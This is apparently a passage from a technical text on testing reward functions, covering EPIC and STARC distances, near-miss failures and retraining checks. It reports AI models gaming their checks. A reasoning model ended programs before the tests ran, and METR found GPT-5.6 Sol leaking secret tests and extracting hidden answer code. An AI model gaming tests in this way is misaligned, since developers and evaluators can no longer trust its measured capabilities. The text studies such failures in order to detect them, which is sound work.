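Developers also use designed rewards to train language models themselves. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 if the answer or code passes and 0 if it fails. These checks use few resources, return the same result every time, and do not require a person who can solve the problem.

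Designed rewards also leave out conditions. Suppose the task is to sort any list of numbers, and the tests contain three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one passes every test without sorting anything. The person who wrote the tests was thinking of programs written to sort any list, and for those programs, passing is good evidence that they work.

Models do find such shortcuts during training. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model being trained on coding tasks had learned to end the program before all the tests had run. The checker counted this as success, although it was not what the developers wanted.

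METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same kind of behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

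The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting every pass as a success makes the estimate at least 24 times as long as it is under the usual rule. Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concludes from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model is not far ahead of its competitors, so the longest estimate mostly reflects success at getting past the checks.

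GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with this setup. METR tested the finished model and did not study its training, so the evaluation doesn't show how the model came to cheat. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

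IRD suggests treating an unexpected way of passing a test like lava. If the developers never saw a model read the hidden tests, their checker doesn't show whether they would accept that behavior, so a cautious model would avoid it or ask. The exact calculation is far from feasible for a large language model, though, because each term of $Z(w)$ requires knowing how the model would behave under a different checker, which could take a separate training run.

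## Testing a reward before and during training

Suppose a success classifier is 99.9% accurate on 10,000 recorded images, and its 10 errors are all failures that it accepts as successes. A policy that stays in one of those 10 states receives the full learned reward without ever doing the task. If success gives a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, staying there forever gives a discounted return of 100, the same as keeping a book on the shelf. High accuracy doesn't prevent this because accuracy weights each state by how often it appears in the recordings, and reinforcement learning changes how often each state is visited.

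### When a small error means a small loss

A limit on a reward's largest error also limits the regret, which here is the true return lost by training on that reward. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, it misjudges any policy's return by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A comparison of two policies can contain two such mistakes, so a policy that looks better under the learned reward can be worse under the true one by at most

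$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this bound. With $\gamma=0.99$ and errors of at most 0.01, the regret is at most 2, while the maximum possible regret is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The classifier's largest error is 1, which gives a bound of 200, above that maximum.

A low *average* error gives the same protection only if the data cover every state well enough. If each state makes up at least one in 10,000 of the recordings, an average error of one in a million guarantees that no single error exceeds 0.01. The classifier's average error is a thousand times too large for this guarantee. If a state is missing from the recordings, even an average error of zero doesn't limit the error in the reward there. Fluri and colleagues (2024) studied this problem. Luo and colleagues, in their *CriticHack* work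 on robot rewards, cite them for the result that low prediction error need not lead to low regret.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising a language model against it. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each as the true reward and the others as flawed copies. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the true reward gained by optimising it was 0.75 when the language model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with full reinforcement learning, where reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards the top answers.

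Even an accurate reward can be poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a common type of reinforcement learning is slow when the reward varies little across the initial policy's behavior. A plain success signal is the extreme case for a policy that never succeeds, since every attempt gets the same reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that training can stall on a bad result that scores below the best one but above the policy's current average. For example, a robot's training could stall if a half-inserted memory module gets a middling score.

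### EPIC

Another approach is to compare the learned reward directly with a trusted one. The numerical difference between them is a misleading measure. Doubling every reward produces a large difference without changing the best policy. Two tiny rewards of opposite sign differ only slightly, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward with

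$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and an action drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential-based shaping in the first term cancels against the averages.

Suppose a gripper can be at a table or a shelf, the reward is 1 for each step that ends at the shelf, and $\gamma=0.9$. Shaping with a potential of 1 at the shelf gives very different numbers, but EPIC's correction removes the difference:

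| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the table | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Table to shelf | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Shelf to table | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Stay at the shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. This correlation does not depend on the scale of either reward. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

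Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under the true reward $R$ is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, where $K$ is an upper limit on the ratio between how often the optimal policies make a transition and how often that transition appears in the collection. The bound also holds for dynamics that the learner never saw, as long as the collection covers the transitions that occur there. However, the bound is loose, since a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 80 when $\gamma=0.99$, $K=10$ and $\lVert R\rVert_2=0.5$.

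Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose the weaknesses of such measures, and it shows why coverage matters. In a maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.001 over an expert's transitions and 0.017 over random movements, but 0.397 over a mixture of the two, which gets past the wall and then wanders. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

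### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (the name stands for standardised reward comparison) with stronger guarantees. One member works as follows:

1. Fix any policy $\pi$, such as random actions, and replace the reward for each action with its advantage under that policy, $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')]-V^\pi(s)$. The next state $S'$ follows the real dynamics.
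2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

Step 1 removes shaping and any change that moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. Step 2 removes scale. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

The theory bounds the loss from above and below. When one policy scores higher than another under the learned reward, switching to it lowers the true return by at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

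EPIC has neither property in this form. Its bound grows with the size of the reward, which can be large even when policies differ little in return. For example, if returns range from 1,000 to 1,001, a loss of 0.5 is half the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank every policy identically. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the dynamics, whereas a STARC distance must be recalculated for each environment.

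On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. STARC's was 0.856 with the same way of measuring size and distance, and 0.873 with a better one. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance to the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still put the rewards in a sensible order, but they were too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

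Both distances need a trusted reward for comparison. A simulator can supply one, but someone teaching a real robot with photographs doesn't have one, and could train on it if they did. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one. They also suggest comparing rewards learned from different data or by different methods and trusting the larger groups of rewards that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the photographs have the same flaw. The distances can also compare two versions of a hand-written reward to check whether an edit changed anything that matters.

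### Held-out failures and near misses

Without a trusted reward, the cheapest test is to score recorded attempts that played no part in training. These should include mistakes that resemble success. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe four kinds:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as lifting an empty gripper.
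- It uses the wrong destination or breaks another condition of the task.
- It reaches the goal and then loses it, as when a shelved book falls out.
- The camera misses the view that would settle the question.

In a test of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, the best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter data. Step-by-step scores correlated more closely with the time elapsed in an attempt than with the actual state of the task, and no model indicated when a video lacked the view needed to judge the outcome. A ranking may be good enough to choose the better of two recordings, but a policy trained on the same score will learn to exploit its errors.

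The results should list each kind of failure separately, because an overall rate can hide a kind that the reward scores poorly. In the *CriticHack* drawer experiments, Robometer scored successes above failures 85% of the time overall. About 17% of the failures involved opening the wrong drawer, and for those the rate was 54%. The rate for the remaining failures must have been about 91%, since $0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85$. In another set of runs, wrong-drawer failures outscored successes more often than not, yet the overall rate was still 81%.

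Training can make a near miss more common even if it scores below success. Luo and colleagues show that this happens to any outcome whose average reward exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Suppose a policy succeeds 17% of the time (score 0.80), opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time (0.75) and otherwise achieves little (0.20). Weighting each outcome's probability by $e^{\text{score}}$, as maximum-entropy methods do, raises success to 25% and wrong-drawer failures to 20%.

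This gives a check that needs only the initial policy's attempts. Before training on a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised that error from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked, but did not raise it in the other two. The check's predictions were right in all nine studies where they used it. It cannot predict a failure that the initial policy never produces, or one that nobody labeled.

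The same test works for written rewards. For a coding task, a near miss might be a program that has memorised the answers to the visible tests.

### A fresh policy on the frozen reward

The next test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy from scratch and measure its true success. This test is especially important for rewards from AIRL and VICE, because the discriminator changes along with its policy and may no longer be able to guide an untrained one.

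A further problem with VICE is that its learned reward is lower in states the policy visits often. Suppose the photographs show the left and right slots equally often, but the final policy fills the left slot 90% of the time. With the best possible discriminator, the frozen reward is then higher for the right slot by $\ln 9\approx2.2$. During training, this bonus would have shrunk as the policy moved to the right slot, but in a frozen reward it stays the same. The bonus is harmless if both slots are acceptable, but it could do harm if it went to a false success that the final policy happened to avoid. The main VICE experiments measured policies that trained alongside the discriminator, so they don't establish how well its rewards can be reused.

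Gleave and colleagues ran the test on AIRL, using the maze from its original transfer experiments. The table gives average true returns, where higher is better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
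| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did as well as those trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on its learned reward did badly even in the original maze. This conflicts with the successful transfer that Fu, Luo and Levine reported for the state-only version. Differences in implementation or tuning may explain the conflict, since Gleave and colleagues found AIRL slow and unstable to train. At the least, a good policy from adversarial training is poor evidence that the learned reward can be reused.

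Rewards learned from comparisons can fail in the same way. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) varied how long a simulated runner trained while its reward was being learned, from one to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained on the learned reward. In the longer runs, most comparisons were between good attempts, so the reward probably contained little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good.

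In a small two-room world, McKinney and colleagues traced some of the failures to false reward peaks in the room the original policy rarely entered. Averaging five reward networks lowered these peaks, and every fresh policy then did at least as well as the original. With a single network, fresh policies did much worse than the original almost as often as they did much better.

Some learned rewards pass when tested by training a new policy on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained new policies on corrected rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, and the results were near-optimal in all three. It still recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used, since longer training may expose errors that didn't come up during the repair.

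A bad result can also come from the learning algorithm. Training the same algorithm on a trusted reward, as in the table's top row, helps show whether the algorithm or the learned reward is at fault. An agent can also get a good result with a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the mistake affects its behavior only when A is out of reach.

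This failure doesn't matter to someone who needs only one policy for one fixed environment, because they can keep the original policy and discard the reward.

### Changed dynamics and scenes

Blocking the way to A would reveal that mistake. Moving a wall shows whether the reward encodes the expert's route, and changing the lighting or adding objects shows whether it depends on irrelevant parts of the image.

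Both the scores and the resulting behaviour need checking. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network on an expert's moves in a simple grid world. The network's output closely matched the true reward there, but adding a second goal block distorted the output. The distorted reward still produced a good policy, so a large change in the scores isn't necessarily harmful. In another case, the network's reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

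When testing a reward, it is easy to overlook randomness in how the agent moves. Gleave and colleagues constructed two grid-world rewards that have the same best policy when every move works as intended. When the agent can slip, one of them makes it worthwhile to walk farther from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so it detects a difference that training in the grid without slipping misses. A test with changed scenes covers only the chosen changes, so the designer should start with those the robot will probably meet.

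### People checking the highest scores

A person can also check the states with the highest rewards, which is how VICE-RAQ chooses its questions. In the opening example, checking 100 random images has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the classifier's 10 errors. If the classifier accepted 1,000 images, checking 100 of those raises the chance to about 65%. Once a policy consistently reaches a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, nearly every high-scoring image will show that state.

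Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that this happened in 89% of failed attempts that opened the wrong drawer, but in only 73% of successful attempts. A person watching the attempts that ended this way would soon have seen the wrong drawer open.

As with VICE-RAQ's questions, checking only high-scoring attempts misses successes that score low, so the check should also include a few low-scoring attempts that look successful to the person. The person should watch each whole attempt from a view that the reward model doesn't have, because the final image may not show that the slot behind the gripper is empty or that the arm hit something on the way.

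### Learned reward against measured success

During training, the designer should plot the learned reward alongside a separate measure of success. This could be a sensor that the reward doesn't use, the simulator's record or a person's judgment of randomly chosen attempts. For a language model trained on coding tests, it could be a set of tests that are never used in the reward. If the learned reward rises but the success rate doesn't, that is a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward, as it is with a fixed classifier.

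Plotting only the success rate can hide a rise in harmful outcomes. When Luo and colleagues trained one set of policies on Robometer, 302 attempts that had previously achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Some successful attempts also opened the wrong drawer, so a count of failures misses them. The share of all attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's record of success. The plot therefore needs a line for each harmful outcome, counted whether or not the task succeeded.

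These lines need enough judged attempts to be readable. With 50 attempts, a measured failure rate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real rise of 5 points would be hard to detect. Luo and colleagues used 512 simulated attempts per policy, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

Once the plot shows which error is growing, the designer can try to remove whatever earns that error reward. Luo and colleagues redrew the images of each simulated attempt so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its starting position, then had Robometer score the redrawn images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer and failed in 10.8% of trials, compared with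 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer reward. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene and an instruction that names every object the robot should move.
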